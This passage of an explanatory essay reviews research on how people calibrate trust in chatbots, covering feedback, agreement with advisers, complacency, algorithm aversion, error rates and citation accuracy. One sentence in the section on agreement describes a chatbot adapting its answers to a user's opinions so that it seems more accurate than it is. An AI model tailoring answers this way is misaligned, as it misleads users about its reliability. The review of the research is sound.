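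However, the feedback in these experiments was better than most people get, because it was immediate, always correct and about a single answer. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a pension may wait years for the result. Someone who uses one to rewrite a job application and gets no interview can't tell whether the rewriting was to blame.

Five short conversations are also very few, but more practice does not guarantee learning. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, gave 377 US residents 160 rounds of AI advice without feedback. In each round, participants estimated from a photograph of a face the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation such as "More likely Over 21", and could then revise their estimate. On average, they moved it about seven percentage points towards the recommendation, and they moved it furthest when the AI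 contradicted a firm opinion. This pattern was the same in earlier and later rounds, though the averages may hide learning by some individuals.

### Judging an adviser by how often it agrees

In some earlier experiments with human or simulated human advisers, participants did learn how accurate an adviser was without feedback. In one, published by Yaniv and Kleinberger in 2000, participants guessed the years of historical events and then saw an adviser's guess. Someone who doesn't know when the American constitution was signed may still know that 1450 is far too early, and trust the adviser less for suggesting it. Jones's questions had only two possible answers, both fairly plausible, so wrong answers were much harder to spot.

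People can also judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested this on 46 volunteers with an average age of 23. The volunteers glimpsed two boxes of dots, said which had more and how sure they were, and then heard a recorded opinion from one of four simulated advisers. Even without feedback, they could tell better advisers from worse ones. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people come to trust an adviser that agrees with them, especially when they feel sure of their own answer.

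The method works if the person is right more often than not and makes errors independently of the adviser. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

A person who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on about 63% of questions, and with a 60% accurate adviser on about 54%. The better adviser agrees more often, so agreement is a rough guide to accuracy. If the person's own accuracy is *a*, the gap in agreement between two advisers is (2*a* − 1) times the gap in their accuracy. The gap in agreement shrinks as *a* falls, and disappears at *a* = 0.5, because someone who is only guessing agrees with every adviser half the time.

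Jones and colleagues designed their experiments so that students could not judge an adviser's accuracy by how often the two agreed. On the four questions that established the adviser's record, students had been confidently right twice and confidently wrong twice, and every adviser agreed with them twice. This made the task harder than the dots task, but it may be a fair model of a non-expert's position, since many people who ask about a drug interaction or a tax threshold could do little better than guess.

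In nine online experiments reported in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), 360 people got to know two computer-generated advisers and then chose which to consult. Without feedback, participants chose the more accurate adviser in 57% of trials in a dots task, where their own answers were right 71% of the time. In a harder task about historical dates, where they were right 59% of the time, they chose it in only 45% of trials, which was not significantly different from choosing at random. With feedback, that rose to 67%. Jaquiery and Yeung point out that participants also had less practice with each adviser in the dates task (15 questions, against 60 in the dots task), so their weaker knowledge may not fully explain the difference.

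When the advisers differed mainly in how often they agreed with participants, people without feedback preferred the one that agreed more often, choosing it 61% of the time in the dots task and 63% in the dates task. People with feedback had no clear preference. When the choice was between an accurate adviser and one that agreed often, people with feedback chose the accurate one 83% of the time, while those without feedback had no consistent preference.

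Agreement between a user and a chatbot is misleading when both make the same mistakes. If a chatbot repeats a common myth about antibiotics that the user already believes, the user will take the error as evidence that the chatbot is accurate. A chatbot that adapts its answers to the user's opinions will also seem more accurate than it is. Checking answers against an independent source avoids both problems.

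### Carrying trust from one task to another

Most people use one chatbot for many purposes, and get much clearer feedback on some than on others. They can see whether a recipe worked, but may never learn whether an explanation of inheritance tax was right. It therefore matters whether the trust they gain in one area carries over to another.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this in an experiment with hypotheses and analysis registered in advance. The 240 participants were adults in the United States with an average age of 42. Each did ten rounds of checking grammar, ten of planning a day's travel and ten of answering questions about pictures, in random order. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would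 be right next time. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

Participants carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Each additional ten percentage points in someone's estimate at the end of one task predicted an estimate about three points higher at the start of the next, or four in a simpler analysis. Someone who finished the first task believing that the AI was right 90% of the time would start the second with an estimate about 12 to 16 points higher than someone who had finished at 50%.

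Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. The AI looked like one system to participants, so poor performance on one task was some reason to expect less of it on another. Some of the apparent carry-over may also reflect personality, because some people give high estimates for everything, though the main analysis partly allowed for that. When the analysis left out people's earlier beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted their starting estimate for the next one. This is better evidence that experience itself carried over, because the first task was assigned at random.

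Carrying some trust over from one area to another is reasonable if a chatbot's abilities in the two areas are correlated. It becomes risky when users can judge the chatbot's answers in only one of them. For example, someone who trusts a chatbot because it writes excellent letters may also trust its medical answers, without getting any feedback that would correct that trust. In Lee and See's terms, such trust lacks specificity.

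Even within a single task, participants learned slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in a person's estimate with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Their version treats a person's starting belief as if it were based on a certain number of earlier answers. They worked out that number by asking participants what they would believe if the next answer were right and if it were wrong.

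Suppose Maureen thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. If the next answer is wrong, her estimate should fall by a tenth under the rule, from 60% to 54%. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required, so a typical person in Maureen's position would stop at about 57%. People who thought the AI was more accurate also let it answer more often.

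Feedback may also be less useful in some settings than in Jones's experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) pooled the results of earlier experiments on people working with AI. Feedback on outcomes was associated with better joint performance in studies where the AI also explained its answers (an effect size of 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.94), but there was no clear association in studies without explanations. The studies also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't establish that the explanations made the feedback useful.

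### Months of real use

Laboratory sessions last an hour at most, and people may learn more over months of ordinary use. The surveys that appear to support this mostly show that people who use chatbots more also trust them more. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 University of Edinburgh students aged 18 to 35. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 among those who used it less.

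That gap could exist even if nobody had learned anything. People who trusted ChatGPT from the start would use it more, and people who had been disappointed by its answers might have cut back, making them infrequent users with low trust. Even if frequent use did raise trust, that would be learning only if people's trust moved closer to ChatGPT's real accuracy, which the survey did not measure. A user who notices no errors for a month will feel reassured even if the chatbot made many.

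Bouyzourn and Birch also interviewed four students, two of whom described something closer to learning. Ishaan, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but lost that trust for complex questions when he looked up its references and found they did not exist. Tom, a computer science undergraduate, came to trust it more after checking its answers and finding them "accurate or close enough". Both students' trust changed after they checked, and both had technical training that most everyday users lack.

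In *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, Zhang (2026) surveyed the same 524 Chinese university students four times between June 2024 and December 2025. Their stated trust in generative AI fell, levelled off, and then rose above its starting point. Nearly all the students were women studying humanities or social sciences, and Zhang does not claim that they represent Chinese students in general. The survey did not test the accuracy of the tools they used, and chatbots improved a good deal over those 18 months. The late rise in trust might therefore be a fair response to better answers or a result of habit.

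Programming makes it unusually easy to learn when to trust an assistant, because faulty code often fails visibly. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. After their first session, 49.3% of them trusted it more than before and 16.9% trusted it less. After extended use, 39.4% reported a further rise in trust and 36.6% reported a fall. The students had become more divided, possibly because some had run into Copilot's limits. But these results, too, are trust ratings, and they don't measure whether the students got better at rejecting bad code.

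This reliance on ratings is common. Of the 33 studies in the review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, 24 measured trust mainly by asking people about it. Diaries come closer to daily life. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who used generative AI for emotional support filled in a form after their conversations over two weeks, describing what had happened and how far they had trusted the system. They could also upload the conversations. Emotional support seldom has a right answer, but if the same method were used for questions about health or money, researchers could check the uploaded answers for errors and see whether people came to accept fewer of the wrong ones. No published study appears to have done this over months, with older adults or anyone else.

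Some answers to the survey by Ryser and colleagues suggest that use alone may teach a person little about a chatbot's accuracy. Most respondents used LLMs at least once a week, but 14% of the users were unsure whether they had ever received a false answer of the kind the survey described. Several seem to have first learned of such errors from an example in the questionnaire. After seeing the example, one who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

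## Rare errors, missed and noticed

The number of false answers that respondent should have noticed depends on how many ChatGPT had given. Published error rates vary widely with the system and the questions, and few come from ordinary use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* is an exception, covering real conversations from 2025 in which the models could search the web. The model gpt-5-thinking, which works through a problem before replying, made at least one major false claim in 4.8% of its answers, compared with 11.6% for the quicker gpt-5-main and 20.6% for the older GPT-4o.

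OpenAI has since replaced those models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, which paying users received that August, makes roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. One set contains medical, legal and financial questions, and another contains conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI picked prompts on which models were likely to fail, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary answer is wrong.

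Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models, tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results. It used SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 hard, short factual questions with known answers. The Miami Herald reports that the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91% in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. Google objected that people don't search for such things and that some of SimpleQA's own answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three points of the same figure on Google's corrected version of the test. That addresses the faulty answers but not the objection about what people search for, because the corrected test asks the same kind of question.

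Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* uses questions closer to those people ask. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 factual and civic questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots repeatedly presented old figures as current and rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Readers who don't already know the correct figure or rule would find these errors hard to spot. Chatbots did worse on rumours. When Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, multiple models repeated misinformation, even after the charity had published articles on them.

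Medical answers can also fail by leaving something out. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a study that compared models' advice on 100 clinical cases with a benchmark developed by 29 physicians. No patient acted on the advice, but it could have caused severe harm in 8.9% of cases for the best model, GPT-5.5, and 24.5% for the worst, Llama 4 Maverick. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (OPB, 2026) reports another study, in which chatbots treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were, though ChatGPT recognised the textbook ones. Patients are also most likely to recognise textbook emergencies, so the chatbots made errors on the cases where patients would have most needed help.

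Some alarming error rates published in 2026 come from tests of much older chatbots. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports an audit in which experts rated 49.6% of answers problematic, 19.6% of them highly so. The researchers ran the audit in February 2025, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, from 2022. They also worded their prompts to draw out misleading answers, so the rates probably overstate what most people would encounter, as AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) points out. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major models failed on 57% of a set of financial questions.

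A model's test score also doesn't account for the person asking. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and other models of its time identified the medical condition in 95% of cases when researchers gave them the written scenario, but in fewer than 35% when people described the same scenarios in conversation.

### What twenty right answers are worth

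Error rates vary, but 5% is close to the figure for gpt-5-thinking in real conversations and makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose Harold uses a chatbot that gets one answer in 20 wrong, at random. His first 20 answers would contain one error on average, but the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. More than a third of people in Harold's position would therefore have no error to learn from, even if they could recognise every one.

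Harold can't recognise every error. If the chatbot errs 5% of the time and he notices one error in five, he notices an error about once in 100 answers (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01), and the chatbot seems to him 99% accurate. It would seem just as accurate if it erred 1% of the time and he noticed every error, or if it erred 10% of the time and he noticed one in ten. He can't tell from his own experience which of these is true, however long he uses the chatbot, because they differ only in the errors he misses.

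| Actual error rate | Chance that 20 answers are all right | Answers per noticed error, if he notices one in five | Checks without an error needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 50 | about 30 |
| 5% | 36% | 100 | about 60 |
| 2% | 67% | 250 | about 150 |
| 1% | 82% | 500 | about 300 |

The last column uses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a chatbot errs at rate *p*, the chance that *n* checked answers are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* checks without an error, any rate up to about 3/*n* is still plausible at the 95% confidence level. If Harold looks up 60 answers and finds them all correct, the chatbot may still be wrong 5% of the time.

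Sixty checks is a lot of work, and the rule assumes that they resemble the questions Harold cares about. Sixty correct answers about recipes put no upper limit on the error rate for questions about medicines. The rule also assumes that the chatbot stays the same. OpenAI changed the models behind ChatGPT for everyone, including free users, on a single day in August 2026, so Harold's checks before that day were of a different system.

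People would struggle to notice if a replacement were slightly worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people had up to 100 trials to report that an aid had become 5% or 10% less reliable without warning. Chance alone makes such a drop hard to notice. If errors occur at random, an aid whose accuracy has dropped from 90% to 85% will still make ten or fewer errors in 100 trials about one time in ten, and so look no worse than before.

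People can learn more about an aid's reliability when they use it for longer and when its errors are more conspicuous. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), a study in the journal *Human Factors*, varied the two together to see how well people estimate reliability. More exposure would make Harold's estimate steadier, but it would settle at 99%. Only errors that he found easier to notice would bring it down towards the true 95%. He might still rank chatbots correctly, since one that erred 1% of the time would seem 99.8% accurate to him, but he would overrate the accuracy of both.

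People who notice an aid's errors often make the opposite mistake. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites experiments in which users underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they had expected it to be flawless and gave each failure too much weight. The same person can therefore overestimate or underestimate an aid's reliability, depending on whether they notice its errors.

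### Why people miss rare errors

Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely when it has usually been right. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the best-known demonstration. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were much worse at catching its failures. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, caught failures very well whether or not the reliability varied.

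Complacency in that experiment therefore came from competing demands on attention as well as from the automation's steady record. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite an earlier review that found unwarranted reliance even when people had only one task, as someone reading a chatbot's answer may. The review found more of it when the output was harder to verify. If so, a non-expert with a medical question is at risk of relying too much on the answer even without distractions. Romeo and Conti found the 35 experiments in their own review mostly by searching for research on professionals, so it provides little evidence about the public.

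Better automation can make the remaining failures harder to catch. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, about 190 people had to accept an aid's good advice and reject its bad advice. Among those who saw the most detail about the aid's reasoning, people with the more reliable aid rejected bad advice less often (*d* = 0.43, a small to moderate difference). Across all participants, though, reliability had no significant effect on rejecting bad advice (*p* = .11), so the evidence for this harm is modest. The evidence is clearer that people with the more reliable aid accepted more of its good advice. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tension in automated driving, where reliability builds trust but may lead drivers to monitor less closely.

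Checking doesn't always help either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns prescribers about unsafe orders, notes that people who consulted drug references more tended to follow fewer wrong prompts. But it cites experiments in which people had opened enough information to see that the automation was wrong and followed it anyway. The researchers call this looking but not seeing. Someone checking a chatbot's answer could similarly open a medicine leaflet, find the drug's name and a reassuring paragraph, and never compare the numbers.

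Visual search studies offer a second line of evidence, without any automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among other objects, a rough imitation of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there.

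Part of that effect may come from people pressing the button too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people take back their last response, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues found the effect harder to reduce in a later, more realistic baggage task, where short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. Everyday chatbot users would not get such bursts. The comparison with chatbots is also loose, because a baggage searcher knows what a knife looks like, while a reader may not know what a wrong answer looks like. Still, if rarity makes even recognisable targets easy to miss, it is unlikely to help readers notice errors they may not recognise.

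It would also leave Harold with even less evidence that the chatbot makes errors, because his chance of noticing an error would fall along with the error rate. Suppose a chatbot improves from ten errors per 100 answers to one, and Harold, who used to notice half of them, now notices a fifth. The errors he notices fall from five per 100 answers to one per 500. He also misses fewer errors, 0.8 per 100 answers instead of five, so he is still better off with the improved chatbot.

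Even careful people can miss a rare failure. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that an operator who divides attention as well as possible will still miss some faults, because watching one gauge leaves less attention for the others. Similarly, a person who checked every recipe from a chatbot would waste a lot of time. To show that a chatbot user was complacent, an experimenter would need to show that the user checked less than the error rate and likely harm justified. Most experiments count only the errors that people missed.

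### Why people give up after one they notice

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the tendency to give up on an automated adviser that has erred. Participants, in a university laboratory and online, made forecasts such as how well MBA students would do, based on their applications. They chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and the true outcomes chose the model less often than those who knew nothing about its performance, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Seeing the human's mistakes, which were larger on average, did much less to discourage people from choosing the human.

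Later experiments support the central finding but narrow it. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, found that a bad forecast reduced people's use of advice more when they thought the advice came from a computer rather than a person. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Watch Me Improve*, found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers that were new to them. A difference appeared only once people were familiar with the adviser and its errors. Evidence that the adviser was learning offset this difference. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

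In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) appeared to find the reverse. They asked people to estimate things like a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them numerical advice. Everyone got the same advice, but people moved their estimates further towards it when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who made forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

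The two sets of results are more compatible than their names suggest. Logg's participants never learned whether the advice was right, so they had no errors to react to. Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model's record were also fairly willing to use it. People seem to be willing to rely on an algorithm at first and turn against it when they see its errors, as we would expect if they assumed that machines don't make mistakes. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, cite research in which people with the highest expectations of automation lost the most trust when it failed.

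Dietvorst's results don't apply directly to chatbots. His participants saw error after error because a forecast of a student's performance is nearly always off by some amount, while a chatbot user sees mostly right answers and an occasional wrong one. In Kahr's experiment with legal cases, where errors were isolated, trust and reliance soon recovered.

Reacting strongly to one rare error can also be statistically sound. Suppose Harold thinks the chatbot's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Twenty right answers would make the lower rate only 2.3 times as likely as the higher one. A single error would make the higher rate five times as likely as the lower one, and it would take about 39 right answers to cancel that out. Harold should therefore give an error much more weight than any one right answer. Dietvorst's participants made their mistake afterwards, when they gave up the model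 for a worse forecaster.

### What decides between the two

Users become averse to an aid only if they notice its errors, and Nourani's insect experiment suggested that noticing them depends partly on expertise. Errors that look easy to avoid seem to damage trust the most. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*. People searched for targets with an aid that failed either on easy trials or only on hard ones. Those who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the hard trials, where they most needed help, and they did worse overall.

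They may have reasoned that an aid which misses something obvious must be hopeless at anything subtle. That inference is fair about people but poor about a chatbot, which can explain a tax rule correctly and then miscount the items in a list. Explaining why such errors happen may help, since Balfe and colleagues cite studies in which people who learned why automation might err kept trusting and using it. They also observed experienced British rail signallers, who work with automation that sets train routes, and found that understanding the system mattered more to trust than its reliability did.

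The consequences of an error affect trust in a less simple way. Severe mistakes lowered trust more than mild ones in Freel's experiment, and Balfe and colleagues note that operators are more likely to stop using automation when its mistake adds work while they are already overloaded. But they also cite findings that small errors, even harmless ones, can greatly reduce trust, while larger errors add progressively less to that loss.

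Whether lost trust changes behaviour depends on what else the person can do. Balfe and colleagues describe simulations of a pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to unreliable automation when conditions became too difficult to manage by hand. Dietvorst's participants had a free alternative, their own forecasts, which they felt able to make. A non-expert with a legal letter and no money for a solicitor may keep using a chatbot even after it makes one bad mistake.

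### A recipe and a dose

Suppose the chatbot tells Harold to bake scones for 15 hours. He notices at once, because he knows roughly how long scones take. The mistake does him no harm, looks like one a child would avoid, and is easily fixed by checking the cookery book on his shelf. All of this favours aversion, and he may go back to the book for good. That would be a small loss if the chatbot's other recipes were better than the book's. The mistake might help him more if it made him warier of the chatbot's other answers. Biswas's experiment showed that people do carry some of their opinion of an AI from one task to another.

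On another day, Harold has a bad headache and the chatbot tells him to take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every three hours. The instructions on British packets are for adults to wait at least four hours between doses and take no more than four doses in 24 hours. Following the chatbot's advice around the clock would double that maximum. Too much paracetamol can damage the liver, but often causes few symptoms on the first day. "Every three hours" also sounds like an ordinary dosing instruction, and the tablets relieve the headache, so Harold counts the answer as a success and is more likely to accept the next one. Similarly, 67% of the students in Jones's experiment gave up a right answer in favour of one from an adviser with a perfect record.

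The correct dose is printed on the packet in his hand, so he could check it in less than a minute. But he sees no reason to check, and a long run of good answers has made him less likely to think of one. If a pharmacist later pointed out the mistake, it would frighten him and seem easy to have avoided, since the right dose was on the packet. He might then stop asking the chatbot about medicines altogether, including questions it answers well.

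A user in Harold's position could easily prefer the more dangerous of two chatbots. In every 100 answers, one chatbot might make four absurd slips and one plausible dosing error, while another makes no absurd slips but three plausible dosing errors. The second has a lower error rate (3% against 5%) and looks perfect to Harold, but it gives him three times as many wrong doses. Developers who corrected only the errors that users reported would tend to remove the absurd slips and leave the wrong doses. OpenAI's set of user-reported failures has this limitation because it contains only errors that somebody noticed. Its separate set of medical, legal and financial prompts doesn't rely on users to notice errors, because another model with web access checks for them.

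## Visible citations and whether people check them

If the chatbot had put an NHS link beside its paracetamol advice, Harold might have trusted the wrong dose even more, or he might have opened the page and found the right one. Many chatbots now show links like this. A link can make an answer look researched at a glance, even if the link is dead. If the page works and the reader opens it, they can also check the answer. The page supports the answer only if it contains what the chatbot wrote, but a page that contradicts the answer can help the reader catch the error.

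### How a link ends up beside a sentence

A language model keeps no record of where it learned things. If someone asks it for a reference and it can't search the web, it writes one the way it writes everything else, by producing likely text. Ishaan, one of the students Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed, looked up references that did not exist, probably because a model had produced them this way.

When a chatbot searches the web, the system turns the user's question into search queries, and a search engine returns pages. The system gives the model extracts from those pages along with the question, and the model writes an answer with markers that the user sees as links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model also draws on its training, so a sentence may not come from the page linked beside it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes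 work by van Dort and Heuss, who traced this process inside one such model. They found that adding a citation and drawing on the cited passage are separate steps, so a model can cite a passage without using it.

Other systems write the answer first and then look for pages that resemble it, so a cited page may well agree with the answer without being its source.

A chatbot can cite a real page that doesn't support its sentence. The page may cover the topic but not the claim, or the model may have dropped an important condition, reversed a finding, or taken a number from one page and linked to another. The reader sees the same small number or icon in every case.

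### What auditors find behind the links

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites to ten models that could search the web. Another language model then compared 761,495 citations with the linked pages, and its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators on samples. For 30.6% of the citations, the chatbot's sentence misrepresented the page or had no basis in it. Most citations either fully supported the sentence or did not support it at all. The researchers also classed 27.1% of the citations as coming from an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

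The models that chose better sources were often worse at representing them. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time and misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A reader who judged citations by the names of the sources would have preferred GPT-5's, even though they were more than three times as likely to misrepresent the page.

Readers could not tell from the answers alone which citations were accurate. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80 to 100% of those citations failed a check against the cited page.

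These figures come from questions on specialist forums, and the researchers could retrieve only 58% of the linked addresses, so the rates for everyday questions may differ. Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations led to pages that no longer existed or were unreachable.

Smaller audits also find that real sources often fail to support the text that cites them. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested models on biomedical research questions and found that, for all but one model, nearly all the cited papers existed. Of 3,342 real citations from DeepSeek-V4, an automated judge rated 41% as supporting the claim, 46% as partly supporting it and 13% as the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 8%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so the full papers may have fully supported some of the claims rated as partly supported.

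AI answers can become more accurate while their citations support them less often. In Oumi's test, Google's AI Overviews became more accurate after the switch to Gemini 3, but The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. An answer may therefore be correct even when a user opens its link and doesn't find the claim there.

How often a chatbot cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources less often than the other five chatbots but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth, at 85.0%. Citation rate and accuracy were not significantly correlated across the six chatbots, though a comparison of only six could easily miss a correlation.

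### Trust in random links

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links raise trust regardless of what they lead to. The researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research. Only 26 were over 60. Each person asked ten questions of their own, and the researchers cut ChatGPT's answers to three sentences. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Among those who saw citations, some got links from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, and others got links picked at random from searches on earlier participants' questions. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

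People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, even though both kinds appeared as plain numbers in brackets and the web address showed only when a reader rested the mouse on the number. The difference presumably came from people who checked the addresses, some of whom may have carried their doubts over to later answers.

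*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) also found, in a large sample chosen to represent the US population, that links and citations increased people's trust in AI search results even when those references were incorrect or invented. Highlighting how certain the system was about its statements made people less willing to trust and share the information, whether certainty was high or low. A useful signal would have lowered trust mainly where certainty was low. In contrast, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment that colour-coded highlighting helped people detect errors.

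The results from Ding and from Li and Aral both concern stated trust. Neither shows that a random link would lead someone to act on a wrong answer, although that is a reasonable worry.

### Whether doubt comes before the check

Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the person rested the mouse on it. People gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked than to answers they didn't. The researchers had predicted this from an idea they take from the philosopher Annette Baier, that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people check because they already doubt the answer.

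Checking the citations could equally have caused the lower trust. Someone who asks about the moon, for example, might hover over the citation, see the address of a cookery site and lose trust. Participants rated each answer only once, so the ratings can't show whether the checking or the distrust came first. Answers with random citations that people had checked scored 7.55 on average, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the benefit of having a citation, or the people who checked may have been sceptical from the start.

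In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people rated how well a chatbot justified its answers, and the researchers recorded whether they opened the sources. When the answer was right, people who opened a source rated the justification 0.25 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who did not. The sources were mostly accurate, so reading one would seldom have given people a reason to mark down a right answer. The small gap probably arose because people who already had doubts, or were generally more critical, were more likely to open a source. When the answer was wrong, the gap grew to 0.79 points. People opened sources about equally often for right and wrong answers, so the extra drop probably came from what they read.

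*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park with only six participants, suggests that what people find when they open a cited source can strongly affect whether they accept the answer. Once participants had opened the source, they accepted 58% of answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated. But an answer can be right even if its source is unrelated. Half the answers in the study were right, so participants who rejected most answers with unrelated sources probably rejected some right ones too.

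### An experiment in which sources helped

Kim and colleagues also measured what people did with the answers. Their 308 participants, all US adults, each answered eight two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves, and they never learned whether they were right. The questions were hard, and fewer than half of a pilot group had answered them correctly. One asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil.

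The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's.

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources on their own made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the improvement was modest, and people still accepted right answers only about five percentage points more often than wrong ones. Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the last row is closest to ordinary use. There, people accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

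Opening a source helped somewhat. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw sources but didn't open any. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people are more likely to open sources. Of those who opened a source when Theta was wrong, 63% still accepted the wrong answer.

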